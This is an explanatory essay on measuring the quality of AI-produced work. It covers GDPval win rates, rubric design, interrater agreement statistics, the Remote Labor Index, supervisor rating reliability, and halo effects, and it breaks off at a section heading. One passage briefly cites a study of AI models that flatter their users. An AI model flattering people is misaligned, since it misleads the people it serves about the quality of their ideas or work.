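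The researchers removed the models' names from the filenames but didn't change the content or style, so the source of each piece of work wasn't fully hidden. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Such clues could have led an expert with strong feelings about AI to judge its work too favourably or too harshly.

Of the seven models in the original 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables ranked above or level with the human's. Its documents and slides stood out for their appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. A single verdict combines these qualities, so appearance affects the score. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers told it to check its files for errors and bad formatting before submitting them. Layout is part of the job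 when a client will see the slides, but a win rate doesn't show whether a model can reason through a budget.

### What a win rate leaves open

Comparison has an advantage over scales because a rater's strictness largely cancels out and nobody has to remember what a 7 should look like. A win rate also needn't hit a ceiling. If models come to beat the human experts nearly every time, evaluators can compare new models with a strong older one instead, as *GDPval* suggests. The new percentages would then mean something different from the old ones, because a win rate depends on the opponent.

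What a comparison can't supply is an absolute level. A standard way to model paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference in quality:

chance that the AI's work wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(AI quality − human quality))

Suppose quality is on a scale where 7 is good enough to use. If the AI's memo is an 8 and the expert's is a 7, the AI wins 73% of the time. It wins just as often if the memos are a 4 and a 3, though neither is good enough to use. The win rate depends only on the difference between the two scores, so no number of further comparisons between the two will show how good either one is.

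GDPval's professionals probably produced mostly usable work, given how they were selected. That makes the second case unlikely and the benchmark's standard demanding. When OpenAI's researchers had other experts look again at GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's.

The difference between losing and being unusable affects the benchmark's own estimates of how much time AI could save. In one scenario, a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The researchers calculate the expected time as

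model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human's time

For GPT-5, the professional's time to do a task unaided averages 404 minutes, review takes 109, and the model needs about 4.5. With a win rate of 39%, the total is about 360 minutes, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast as without the model. But the formula assumes that the professional redoes everything that isn't better than an expert's version. If the professional instead accepted any work that was good enough, and a hypothetical 60% of GPT-5's deliverables were, the total would drop to about 275 minutes, or 1.47 times as fast. The calculation therefore needs an acceptance rate, which comparisons with an expert's work don't measure.

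A score of 50% marks equality with the experts only if each tie counts as half a win. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the experts, and wins 40% of comparisons, loses 40% and ties the rest. Its win rate is 40%, but its rate of wins and ties together is 60%. The 39% for GPT-5 counts only wins, while the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 includes ties, so the difference between those figures overstates the gap between the models.

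After an expert has spent an hour on two deliverables and ranked them, an evaluator can also ask whether each one is fit to use, which takes little extra time. The answers for the human's version would be as valuable as those for the AI's, because they would show how often professionals meet the standard themselves.

### Breaking the work into criteria

A rubric splits one large judgement into many small ones. A rubric for the budget memo might have separate items for whether the memo gives the correct overspend, separates fares from trips, and recommends a course of action.

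Scoring work against separate criteria shows developers which ones their model failed, whereas GDPval's researchers had to work out the models' weaknesses by sorting through the experts' written explanations. Small questions are also often easier to answer. A rater who is unsure whether a memo meets the standard of an average worker can still tell whether it contains a recommendation.

Rubrics may also limit the halo effect, in which a judge's verdict on one quality influences the next. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares how several AI models apply rubrics to material that people have already judged. Some evaluators give a judge the whole rubric at once, but Rao and Callison-Burch mainly use one criterion at a time, which research recommends for limiting halo. This requires many more requests to the model, although the cost rises by much less.

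A criterion can be a yes-or-no question or a small rating scale with ordered levels. Levels allow for partial success, but as with any rating scale, it can be unclear what each level means. In a set of essays by language learners that Rao and Callison-Burch used, 46.8% of the raters' average scores fell exactly halfway between two levels. These were rounded up, so the rounding rule determined nearly half of the scores treated as correct.

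A score depends heavily on who writes the criteria. In *GDPval*, a trained expert drafted the rubrics for the automated grader, and someone from the task's occupation reviewed them. A language model then suggested improvements, which an expert checked. *Integrating behavioral assessment in instructional design for competency-based medical education*, a guide for people who train doctors, similarly advises subject experts and assessment specialists to work together and plan how to rate unclear cases. Such planning is sensible for any rubric that will be used to grade thousands of deliverables.

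Adding up points can give a minor error and a serious one the same weight. Suppose the memo's rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. A memo that only lacks a date and a memo that only gets the overspend wrong both score 9 out of 10. A manager could add the date in a few seconds, but the wrong overspend would mislead anyone who relied on the memo.

Heavier weights only partly solve this. If the correct overspend is worth ten points and the other nine criteria are worth one each, the memo without a date gets 18 out of 19, or 95%, and the memo with the wrong overspend gets 47%. But a memo that states the correct overspend and does nothing else gets 53%, more than a memo that gets only the overspend wrong. Unlike a sum of points, a rule that the memo fails if the overspend is wrong can treat the correct figure as necessary but not sufficient. The chains of criteria in JobBench work similarly,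 since one miss forfeits the points for the whole chain. Both solutions require the author to know in advance which mistakes ruin the work.

Rubric writers can't foresee everything, and they tend to foresee what is easy to check. In performance appraisal, the National Research Council found evidence that countable measures lead to too much emphasis on the concrete parts of a job. It also warned that long lists of tasks and standards for managers could focus raters on trivial criteria. A memo can contain every required element and still bury its recommendation on page four or antagonize the sales department with its tone. It can also get no credit for solving the problem in a way the rubric writer didn't think of.

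More criteria don't always give more information. Appraisal research found that ratings of specific aspects of performance added relatively little to the overall rating because of halo, the tendency of a rater's general impression to influence each specific rating. Sadacca and colleagues built 13 separate scales, then concluded that the average of all 13 would make a highly reliable score for their purposes. Yes-or-no checks of facts are probably less prone to halo than ratings of leadership or initiative, since a rater who likes the work overall can't easily mark a missing figure as present. A general impression can more easily sway ratings on criteria such as "professional tone" or "sound reasoning".

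An evaluator can test a rubric by asking experienced people whether they would use the work, without showing them the scores. If they reject work that scored well, the rubric is probably missing criteria or giving some too little weight. It may also be penalizing things that don't matter to people who do the job, if they accept work that scored badly.

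## Measuring how far raters agree

Two experienced paralegals can read the same case summary, use the same scale, and still disagree about whether the summary is good enough to use. Researchers have several statistics for measuring agreement. They measure different things, and one can reach its maximum while another is close to zero on the same set of ratings.

### Five summaries and two raters

In the earlier example, one paralegal scores five case summaries 4, 7, 7, 9 and 8, and a stricter colleague scores them 2, 5, 5, 7 and 6. At the threshold of 7, the first accepts four summaries and the second accepts one.

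The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which both raters give the same verdict. These two raters agree on two of the five summaries, or 40%. Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for agreement by chance, and two people flipping coins would agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

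kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. The first paralegal accepts 80% of the summaries and the second 20%, so they would both accept 16% of the time and both reject 16% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 32%, and kappa is (0.40 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or 0.12. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The guide describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable. Fleiss' kappa is a related statistic for more than two raters. In their basic form, both statistics treat scores of 6 and 7 as the same level of disagreement as scores of 1 and 9, although weighted versions of Cohen's kappa give partial credit when scores are close.

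Krippendorff's alpha starts from the size of the disagreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, the disagreement is usually the squared difference. The paralegals always differ by 2, so their observed disagreement is 4. The average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from all ten is 8.44, so alpha is 1 − 4/8.44, or 0.53. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out that alpha can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and categories or ranks as well as numbers, which makes it convenient when each person rates only some of the work. But alpha depends on how much the work varies in quality. If every summary is about equally good, scores drawn at random are close together, and even small differences between raters produce a low alpha.

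The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the work. One version, called absolute agreement, counts differences in strictness as error:

ICC = variance between summaries / (variance between summaries + variance between raters + remaining error)

With the usual formula for samples, the variance between the summaries is 3.5, the variance between the raters is 2, and there is no remaining error. The ICC is 3.5/5.5, or 0.64. The consistency version of the ICC leaves out the variance between raters, so here it is 1.

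| Statistic | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement on acceptance | 40% | How often do the verdicts match? |
| Cohen's kappa on acceptance | 0.12 | How much better than chance is that? |
| Krippendorff's alpha on scores | 0.53 | How small are the raters' disagreements compared with those between random scores? |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.64 | How much of the variation comes from the work, if strictness counts as error? |
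| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | How much comes from the work, if strictness doesn't count? |

### Agreement on rank and on level

The paralegals agree completely on which summaries are better than others (rank) but poorly on how good the summaries are (level). An ordinary correlation between their scores would also be 1, because it ignores any constant difference between two raters. Agreement on rank may be enough to find out which of two AI models writes better summaries, if each rater scores both models. It isn't enough to estimate an acceptance rate, because the first paralegal would report that 80% of the summaries are acceptable and the second would report 20%.

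Raters can also give similar scores but rank the answers differently. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people scored AI-written evidence and explanations for German fact-checks from 0 to 10. Their scores differed by only 0.84 points on average, yet the average alpha was 0.157. Most of the scores fell in such a narrow range that even a gap of less than a point was large compared with the differences between claims. Such raters could agree quite well on an average score but be little help in choosing the best answer.

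An ICC can also describe the consistency of a single rater's scores or of the average of several raters' scores. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), three people scored how closely AI-written research decisions matched the human originals, and the ICC for their average was 0.72. The Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.46 for a single rater, which is the figure to compare with studies that used one rater for each piece of work.

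### When almost every verdict is the same

A well-known weakness of kappa is that it can be low even when raters usually agree, if they accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 memos. If each accepts 60 memos, chance agreement is 52% and kappa is 0.58. If each accepts 90, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11.

Raters can agree on most items and still have a low or even negative kappa. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers agreed on whether an answer was free of invented information 74% of the time, but kappa was negative because they judged nearly all the answers to be free of it. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether individual comments from peer reviews of research papers were correct. They agreed 84.7% of the time on human reviewers'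 comments (kappa 0.12) and 87.6% of the time on AI reviewers' comments (kappa 0.47).

Both studies also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. If two raters have the same acceptance rate, their chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is

for kappa: 1 − 2 × acceptance rate × (1 − acceptance rate)

for AC1: 2 × acceptance rate × (1 − acceptance rate)

For the raters who each accept 90 of 100 memos, chance agreement is 82% in kappa's formula and 18% in AC1's, so kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. The AC1 formula assumes that when nearly all verdicts are the same, most of the cases were probably easy and the raters seldom guessed. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI that analyzes video, uses AC1 because its checkers marked most items "acceptable".

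That assumption is reasonable if the raters looked carefully at every item, but two people who approve everything without reading it would also get a perfect AC1. The two raters who each accept 90 memos and agree on 80 never reject the same memo. That is a serious problem if the purpose is to find bad memos, and it can't be seen from either the 80% or the AC1. A study should therefore report how many items both raters accepted, how many both rejected, and how many they disagreed about.

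### The Remote Labor Index's 94.4%

In the *Remote Labor Index*, three people judge each deliverable independently, and the majority verdict counts. The researchers revised the instructions and checked the raters' work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%. Agreement was 94.4% with the final instructions, which they describe as high reliability.

The agents in the original 2025 study did so badly that raters could have agreed nearly all the time without looking at the work. If two raters each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random, they would agree 95.1% of the time, which is more than 94.4%. If they each accepted 5%, they would agree 90.5% of the time.

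It would be wrong to conclude that the raters did no better than chance. That depends on how often individual raters accepted work in the sample behind the 94.4%. The published acceptance rates, from 0.8% to 2.5%, are majority verdicts that the researchers then checked. Individual raters must have accepted more than that in the agreement sample. If 94.4% is the average agreement between pairs of raters, they disagreed 5.6% of the time, and each disagreement involves one acceptance and one rejection. The average rater must therefore have accepted at least 2.8%. Kappa rises quickly above that minimum:

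| Individual acceptance rate | Chance agreement | Kappa if raters agree 94.4% of the time | Chance that a second rater accepts what the first accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 94.6% | −0.03 | 0% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 | 72% |

The majority rule narrows the range of possible kappa values. When three raters split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so a 5.6% disagreement rate between pairs means that about 8.4% of deliverables got a split vote. If the majority accepted 2.5% of the sample, the best agent's published rate, individual raters would have accepted on average between 3.6% of deliverables (if every majority acceptance had a dissenter) and 5.3% (if every majority acceptance was unanimous). Kappa would be between 0.20 and 0.44. On that assumption, the raters agreed more than chance would predict, but much less strongly than the 94.4%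 agreement rate suggests, and split votes were over three times as common as majority acceptances.

The researchers' other checks are better evidence because they address whether the verdicts were right, which agreement can't show. The researchers reviewed every acceptance themselves, and two of them reassessed a random sample of 50 projects and found no work that the raters had wrongly rejected. But a sample of 50 can't rule out rare mistakes. The researchers put the rate of wrong rejections at no more than 5.8%, with 95% confidence, a limit more than twice the best agent's acceptance rate.

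The researchers also expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex. In 2025 many deliverables had glaring errors, such as a video that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and raters needed only 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether to accept the work. The researchers suggest that more experienced raters and longer evaluations could limit the decline.

The work has improved since then. By July 2026 the best acceptance rate was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its examples show how flaws have become harder to spot. Fable 5's design for a ring looked much better than earlier AI work but had crudely rounded prongs on closer inspection. In another project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a realistic picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.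 A rater who looked only at the picture might accept work that a rater who opened the model would reject.

The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page still gives the agreement figure as 94.4%. If individual raters now accept 15.8% of an agent's work, they would agree by chance only 73.4% of the time, so 94.4% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.79. If agreement fell to 85%, kappa would still be 0.44, the top of the estimated range for 2025. So a drop in raw agreement wouldn't necessarily mean that the raters had become less reliable.

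### GDPval's 71%

Experts for *GDPval* agree 70.8% of the time on whether an AI model's deliverable is better than a professional's, but "agree" has an unusual meaning here. Each verdict is worth 1 if the expert prefers the AI's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts,

agreement = 1 − the difference between their verdicts

Two identical verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss scores 0.5. The 70.8% is the average of these scores. It could mean that 70.8% of pairs matched exactly and the rest were opposites, or that only 41.6% matched exactly and every disagreement involved a tie. An expert who called every comparison a tie would average at least 50% agreement with any colleague.

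On this definition, chance agreement between experts from the same pool is at least 50%. Correcting for chance as kappa does then gives at most (0.708 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.42. The real figure is probably lower, because chance agreement is higher for models that usually lose. GPT-4o beat the human professional in 12.5% of comparisons. If there were no ties, two experts who picked winners at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-5, which won 39% of comparisons.

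In the benchmark, agreement is highest for the weakest models. The researchers say this is because these models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. That is plausible, but nearly all the verdicts on weak models go the same way, which would raise agreement even if the experts were no better at judging their work.

Weighted kappa and the version of alpha for ordered categories can both handle verdicts in which a tie falls between a win and a loss, though the researchers say this order makes kappa and alpha less suitable for their data. Weighted kappa gives half credit for a tie, just as their own measure does. Either statistic would have shown how much of the 70.8% agreement was due to chance.

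In another part of the study, other experts looked again at GPT-5 deliverables that had lost their original comparisons, and judged GPT-5's work to be better in 23% of their ratings. A single expert's verdict on one comparison is therefore weak evidence, though an average over hundreds of tasks can still be informative.

When the Remote Labor Index asks raters to compare pairs of AI deliverables, their agreement is similar to that of GDPval's raters, although the two benchmarks' main agreement figures look far apart. The Remote Labor Index's raters chose the same one of three answers (one deliverable, the other, or neither) 56.9% of the time, and picked opposite deliverables 5.9% of the time. If both figures describe pairs of votes, giving half credit for the remaining 37.2% produces an agreement of 75.5% on GDPval's definition. Raters find it harder to choose between two flawed deliverables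 than to see that neither is fit for a client.

### Other ratings of work and AI

Other recent studies report chance-corrected agreement ranging from near zero to almost perfect. In some of them, raters gave opinions about tasks and had no deliverable to examine. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked AI experts how far current systems could automate 844 tasks from O*NET and how much human involvement each task would need. The alphas were 0.539 and 0.511, respectively. The researchers added reviews where necessary to keep the ratings of each task close together, so experts might agree less without that safeguard. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) reports average ICCs of 0.634 and 0.629 for people's ratings of work tasks, including how creative or routine they are.

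Raters don't necessarily agree more when they can see what they are rating. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored packages of instructions that AI agents use for medical research. The ICC for a single rater was 0.30, and the scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by as much as 50.6. *MedSkillAudit* attributes the disagreement partly to the experts having no reference examples to guide them before they started. Experts in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had several rounds of practice before scoring conversations for conflict resolution and project management, but their kappas were still only 0.45 to 0.64.

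At the high end, *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports alphas from 0.969 to 0.994 for AI-made presentations, documents, spreadsheets and projects that combine them. Experienced users of office software judged whether each output satisfied, partly satisfied or failed each requirement in a rubric. The specific requirements and a practice round on eight outputs probably helped them agree. But the sample also made high alphas easier to get, because Liu and colleagues deliberately included work from every score band, from missing files to nearly perfect results. Missing files are easy to agree on, and the wide range of quality raises alpha by increasing the disagreement expected by chance. The same raters could get a much lower alpha on a set of spreadsheets that were all decent.

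Pooling different criteria can have a similar effect. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 for whether an answer is complete, but only 0.12 to 0.27 for its relevance, clarity and scope. Pooling all the ratings gives 0.54, higher than the average for the separate criteria. Two raters who both give high marks for clarity and low marks for completeness will appear to agree in the pooled data, even if they disagree about which answers are clear.

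Agreement also tends to be worse on fine distinctions. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of AI models that flatter their users, had people judge whether each response was flattering and how flattering it was on a five-point scale. The average kappa was 0.58 for the first judgment and 0.21 for the second. Part of that drop may come from how kappa was calculated, if it gave no credit for near misses. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark of business cases, avoids that problem by reporting the gaps between scores. Its three raters agreed 90% to 100% of the time on broad checks, such as whether a question was usable, but only 46.7% of pairs of scores for the same work were within ten percentage points of each other. Some raters gave more partial credit than others, and some wrote more detailed rubrics.

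Asking for a yes-or-no verdict does not ensure that raters agree if the question is broad. Reviewers in *Curated retrieval* agreed most on whether an answer had the right scope, with an AC1 of 0.83, and least on whether it was "publishable", at 0.29. These figures are imprecise because only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer. But the result makes sense, because reviewers must weigh everything else about an answer to decide whether it is publishable. They must do the same to decide whether a memo or legal summary is acceptable.

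We can't calculate any of these figures for the MIT survey's 60% acceptance rate, because each response had only one rater. If two workers each accepted 60% of responses at random, they would agree 52% of the time. Raters who reject nearly everything would agree by chance far more often, so a study with two raters per MIT response would have much more room to show agreement beyond chance.

### How well supervisors agree

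Organizational psychologists usually measure agreement by correlating two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. In most of this research, different employees have different pairs of supervisors, so differences in strictness lower the correlation.

The usual figure of 0.52 for interrater reliability comes from a 1996 meta-analysis by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, which drew about three quarters of its people from a single large study. Later analyses have mostly found higher figures. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) used a method that stops large studies from dominating and found 0.65 across 132 samples. The figure was 0.68 for nonmanagerial jobs and 0.57 for managers, whose work may be harder to observe or define. The paper therefore advises against using one average for every job.

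Who does the rating also matters. Many earlier studies compared an employee's direct supervisor with someone more senior, who may rarely see the employee work. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, included only studies where both raters directly supervised the employee. They found just 22 such samples, with an average interrater reliability of 0.65.

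Ratings collected only for research tend to be more reliable than those used for decisions about pay or promotion. One analysis of 224 samples found a reliability of 0.61 for research ratings and 0.45 for ratings used in such decisions. Speer and colleagues found a smaller gap, with 0.67 for research ratings and 0.60 for operational ones. Ratings of AI work are closer to research ratings in this respect.

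These correlations are not directly comparable with kappas or alphas, and employees may vary more or less than AI deliverables do. Still, the correlations give no reason to think that people who rate AI work are unusually inconsistent, since supervisors also disagree a good deal, often after working with an employee for months. The advice against a grand average also applies to AI evaluation. Agreement on spreadsheets rated with a detailed rubric doesn't show how well raters agree on lesson plans, so a benchmark that covers many occupations should measure agreement separately for different kinds of work.

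### What disagreement means

Psychologists disagree about how much of the difference between two supervisors' ratings is error. In 2000, Scullen, Mount and Goff attributed much of the variation in ratings to the individual rater. In the same year, Murphy and DeShon argued that there was no clear reason to treat all of that variation as error. One supervisor may mostly see an employee with clients, while another sees the employee organizing deliveries. If the employee is good with clients and bad at logistics, the supervisors should give different ratings, which can both be accurate.

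Schmidt and colleagues replied that researchers should count differences between raters as error when they correct for unreliable ratings. On this view, those differences consist of things like leniency, halo, mood and random mistakes.

Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, tried to estimate how much reliability depends on whether differences between raters count as error. In two sets of supervisor ratings, effects connected with the rater explained more than 49% of the variance, while a general effect for the employee explained more than 27%. As a rounded example, if the general effect accounts for 30% of the variance, raters for 50% and other errors for 20%, reliability is 0.30 when all the variation between raters is treated as error. It rises to 0.50 if 20 of the raters' 50 percentage points reflect real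 differences in what the employee did. Jackson and colleagues used research on job simulations to estimate a plausible share of rater variance that reflects such differences, and concluded that even a moderate share would raise reliability considerably. They also reject the view that all rater variance reflects real differences, because even highly trained raters make mistakes when they watch people in standardized exercises.

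In fields such as healthcare and occupational safety, two people often watch the same worker at the same time, and the reliability of their ratings is provisionally estimated at around 0.8. This suggests that supervisors disagree partly because they see different work, although those fields may also have clearer standards.

Raters of AI work all receive the same deliverable, so Murphy and DeShon's explanation mostly doesn't apply to them. If one paralegal accepts a summary and another rejects it, both have seen the same work, so their disagreement is better attributed to the individual raters. Large deliverables are an exception because raters may inspect different parts, as with the bathroom picture and its malformed 3D model. But the person who skipped the model missed something that every rater was supposed to judge, whereas a supervisor can't be expected to see every meeting.

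Raters can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Finance managers can all read a budget memo correctly and still disagree about whether it should assign blame. Such disagreement is more likely when raters are asked what a manager would accept, since raters from different firms may each be right about their own managers. A majority vote would produce a single verdict, but it would hide that the memo is usable in some offices and not in others.

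Evaluators can separate carelessness from differences in standards by asking the same people to rate some of the work again after a few weeks. A rater who gives a different verdict the second time was probably unsure or inattentive. If two raters disagree and both repeat their original verdicts, they are probably applying different standards. Raters' written reasons also help, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index already collect them. If one rater rejects a memo because the total is wrong and the other never mentions the total, someone can check the arithmetic. If both discuss the same paragraph and reach opposite conclusions, the evaluator has to decide whose standard the acceptance rate is meant to represent.

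## Halo, leniency and the training of raters

Two raters can agree about a budget memo because both judged it correctly, or because its attractive layout impressed them both. Halo occurs when a rater's general impression of a piece of work affects their ratings of its separate qualities. It is one of several errors that follow a pattern and so don't average out. Raters can also be consistently severe or lenient, marking everything down or up. A mediocre memo's score can also rise or fall depending on which other memos the rater sees alongside it.

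### True and illusory halo

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated 0.58 with ratings of leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. A link between intelligence and leadership is believable, but a cadet's build reveals little about his intelligence. The textbook attributes the correlations to judges' tendency to rate people they like high on every good quality.

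Some qualities tend to occur together. An analyst who checks her figures probably checks her spelling too, so even a perfect rater would often give her memos high marks for both. Psychologists call this real correlation true halo. Illusory halo, a term from a 1981 review by Cooper, is the additional correlation that exists only in the rater's mind.

A simple model shows why a high correlation can't tell them apart. Suppose a rater scores memos for accuracy and clarity, and each score is the memo's real quality plus the rater's general impression multiplied by a weight, h. If the two qualities and the impression all vary equally, and the impression has nothing to do with either quality, then

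correlation between the ratings = (true correlation + h²) / (1 + h²)

A correlation of 0.60 between a rater's accuracy and clarity scores could arise because the two qualities really correlate at 0.60 in the memos and the rater has no illusory halo (h = 0). It could also arise if the two qualities are unrelated and the rater has an h of 1.22. Having one person score accuracy and another score clarity can help distinguish these cases, because one person's private impression then can't link the two sets of scores.

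| True correlation | Weight of impression (h) | Same rater scores both | Two raters with separate impressions | Two raters with the same impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1.22 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, used comparisons within and between raters to analyze 90 years of studies. After controlling for halo and three other kinds of measurement error, they still found a general factor that accounted for 60% of the variance. People who are good at one part of a job tend to be good at the rest. But illusory halo also inflated the correlations between different parts of the job, by 33% when supervisors did the rating and by 63% when colleagues did. If two skills really had a correlation of 0.45, it would appear as about 0.60 in supervisors'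 ratings and about 0.73 in colleagues'.

The 60% depends heavily on the corrections. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* reports that the general factor accounts for only 27.4% in the uncorrected correlations between raters. Anyone who doubts that differences between supervisors are mostly error will also doubt the 60%. The existence of some true halo is less controversial. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, had already concluded that individual raters' halo couldn't explain all of the overlap, although psychologists disagreed about what else did.

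Ratings also respond little to true halo, the actual correlation between different aspects of performance. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), people rated sets of videotapes in which these aspects were strongly or barely correlated. The correlations between their ratings changed only slightly from one set to another, and only extreme differences between the tapes changed them reliably. People overestimated the correlations only when the true ones were small.

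Kevin Murphy and two colleagues reviewed this research in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) and proposed a moratorium on using measures of halo to judge the quality of ratings in applied research, because nobody had found a good way to separate the true part of halo from the illusory part. The same caution applies to an AI benchmark on which ratings of accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.8. The raters may be careless, or the more accurate models may also be clearer.

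### One instructor in two moods

The last column of the table shows a limit of comparing raters. If both raters form the same impression, their scores will correlate as they would with true halo. This is a serious problem for ratings of AI work, because everyone who opens a memo sees the same headings and charts. To measure a shared impression, a researcher has to change it and keep everything else the same.

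In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed each of 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a noticeable accent. He was warm and respectful toward students in one interview, and cold and distrustful in the other. The students rated how much they liked him on an eight-point scale, and their ratings averaged 5.48 for the warm interview and 3.18 for the cold one.

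The students also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but a large majority of the second found it irritating.

The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both versions without sound to another 34 students, who gave nearly the same ratings of his appearance and mannerisms in both. A silent video can't show whether he kept his accent the same, so the result for the accent is less certain.

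Most students denied that their liking for the instructor had affected their ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent. Those who saw the cold interview even believed the reverse, that these traits had made them like him less. Asking raters whether a memo's layout influenced their scores for accuracy is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall that is closer to rating written work. Male students gave an essay a higher mark when they thought the writer was an attractive woman than when they thought she was an unattractive one. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor. Nisbett and Wilson point out that this wasn't strictly a study of halo, since it varied one trait of the writer instead of an overall impression. But the students had the whole essay in front of them, so they weren't just filling in missing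 information.

### Polish and accuracy in AI work

A rater who can't check a figure in a memo may judge it by how careful the memo looks. This is often sensible with human work, because someone who is careful with layout may also be careful with arithmetic. A language model can produce neat headings and fluent sentences even when its figures are wrong, so polish is probably a weaker sign of accuracy in its work than in a person's.

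In *GDPval*, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance and GPT-5 did best on accuracy, which suggests that a model can be better on one quality without being better on the other. This also counts against an extreme form of halo, in which experts who liked a document's appearance would also have praised its accuracy.

But these findings rely on the reasons experts wrote down. The researchers grouped those reasons and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions. Nisbett and Wilson's students sincerely gave the wrong reasons for their ratings, and experts may do the same. An expert put off by ugly slides may look harder for a missed instruction, find one, and give that as the reason.

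The closest *GDPval* comes to a test of halo is a change to GPT-5's instructions that raised its win rate by five percentage points. The change eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs, and reduced the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. But the new instructions also told GPT-5 to check that its work was correct and to avoid wordiness, so better content may explain some of the gain. Even if the gain came from layout alone, it would be evidence of halo only if the better layout had led experts to judge unchanged figures as more accurate.

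An evaluator could test whether layout affects ratings of accuracy by making two versions of each memo with identical words and figures, one carefully laid out and one plain. Half of the memos would contain a deliberate error. Each rater would see only one version and judge only its accuracy. If raters judged the attractive versions to be more accurate, or missed more of the errors in them, layout would be the cause. If raters considered about 60% of the memos accurate, the evaluator would need about 1,500 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, far fewer than the 60,845 ratings in the MIT survey. The evaluator could test the effect of length in the same way by adding sentences that contain no new information.

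Until someone runs such a test on a benchmark, its users can't tell how much of a good accuracy score is due to appearance. Giving raters plain text removes the effect of layout, but not of confident, fluent prose.

### Strict and lenient raters

Severity matters most when many scores are close to the acceptance threshold. In the MIT survey, 10.3% of responses scored exactly 7, the lowest passing score. If every rater had been one point stricter, the acceptance rate would have been 49.7% instead of 60%.

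Differences in rater severity do little harm to comparisons between models if each rater scores all of the models. Comparisons between occupations are more vulnerable, because different people rate each occupation. Legal work had the lowest acceptance rate of any job family in the survey, which may mean that AI is worse at legal tasks or that people with legal experience rate more harshly.

Strictness is an error only when a rater is stricter than the managers whose verdict the rater is supposed to predict. If managers in law firms do send back more drafts, a paralegal who predicts this is right to give low scores.

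An evaluator can find unusually strict or lenient raters by giving several people in the same occupation some of the same answers to rate. Davis (2014), who studied people scoring spoken answers in language tests, measured severity with Rasch analysis, a statistical method that estimates both how strict each rater is and how good each answer is. Because this requires overlap between raters, strictness is harder to compare across occupations. A paralegal can't judge a repair manual, for example. But some tasks, such as writing a polite email to a customer about a delay, are common enough for people in many jobs to rate the same examples.

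### Five answers in a row

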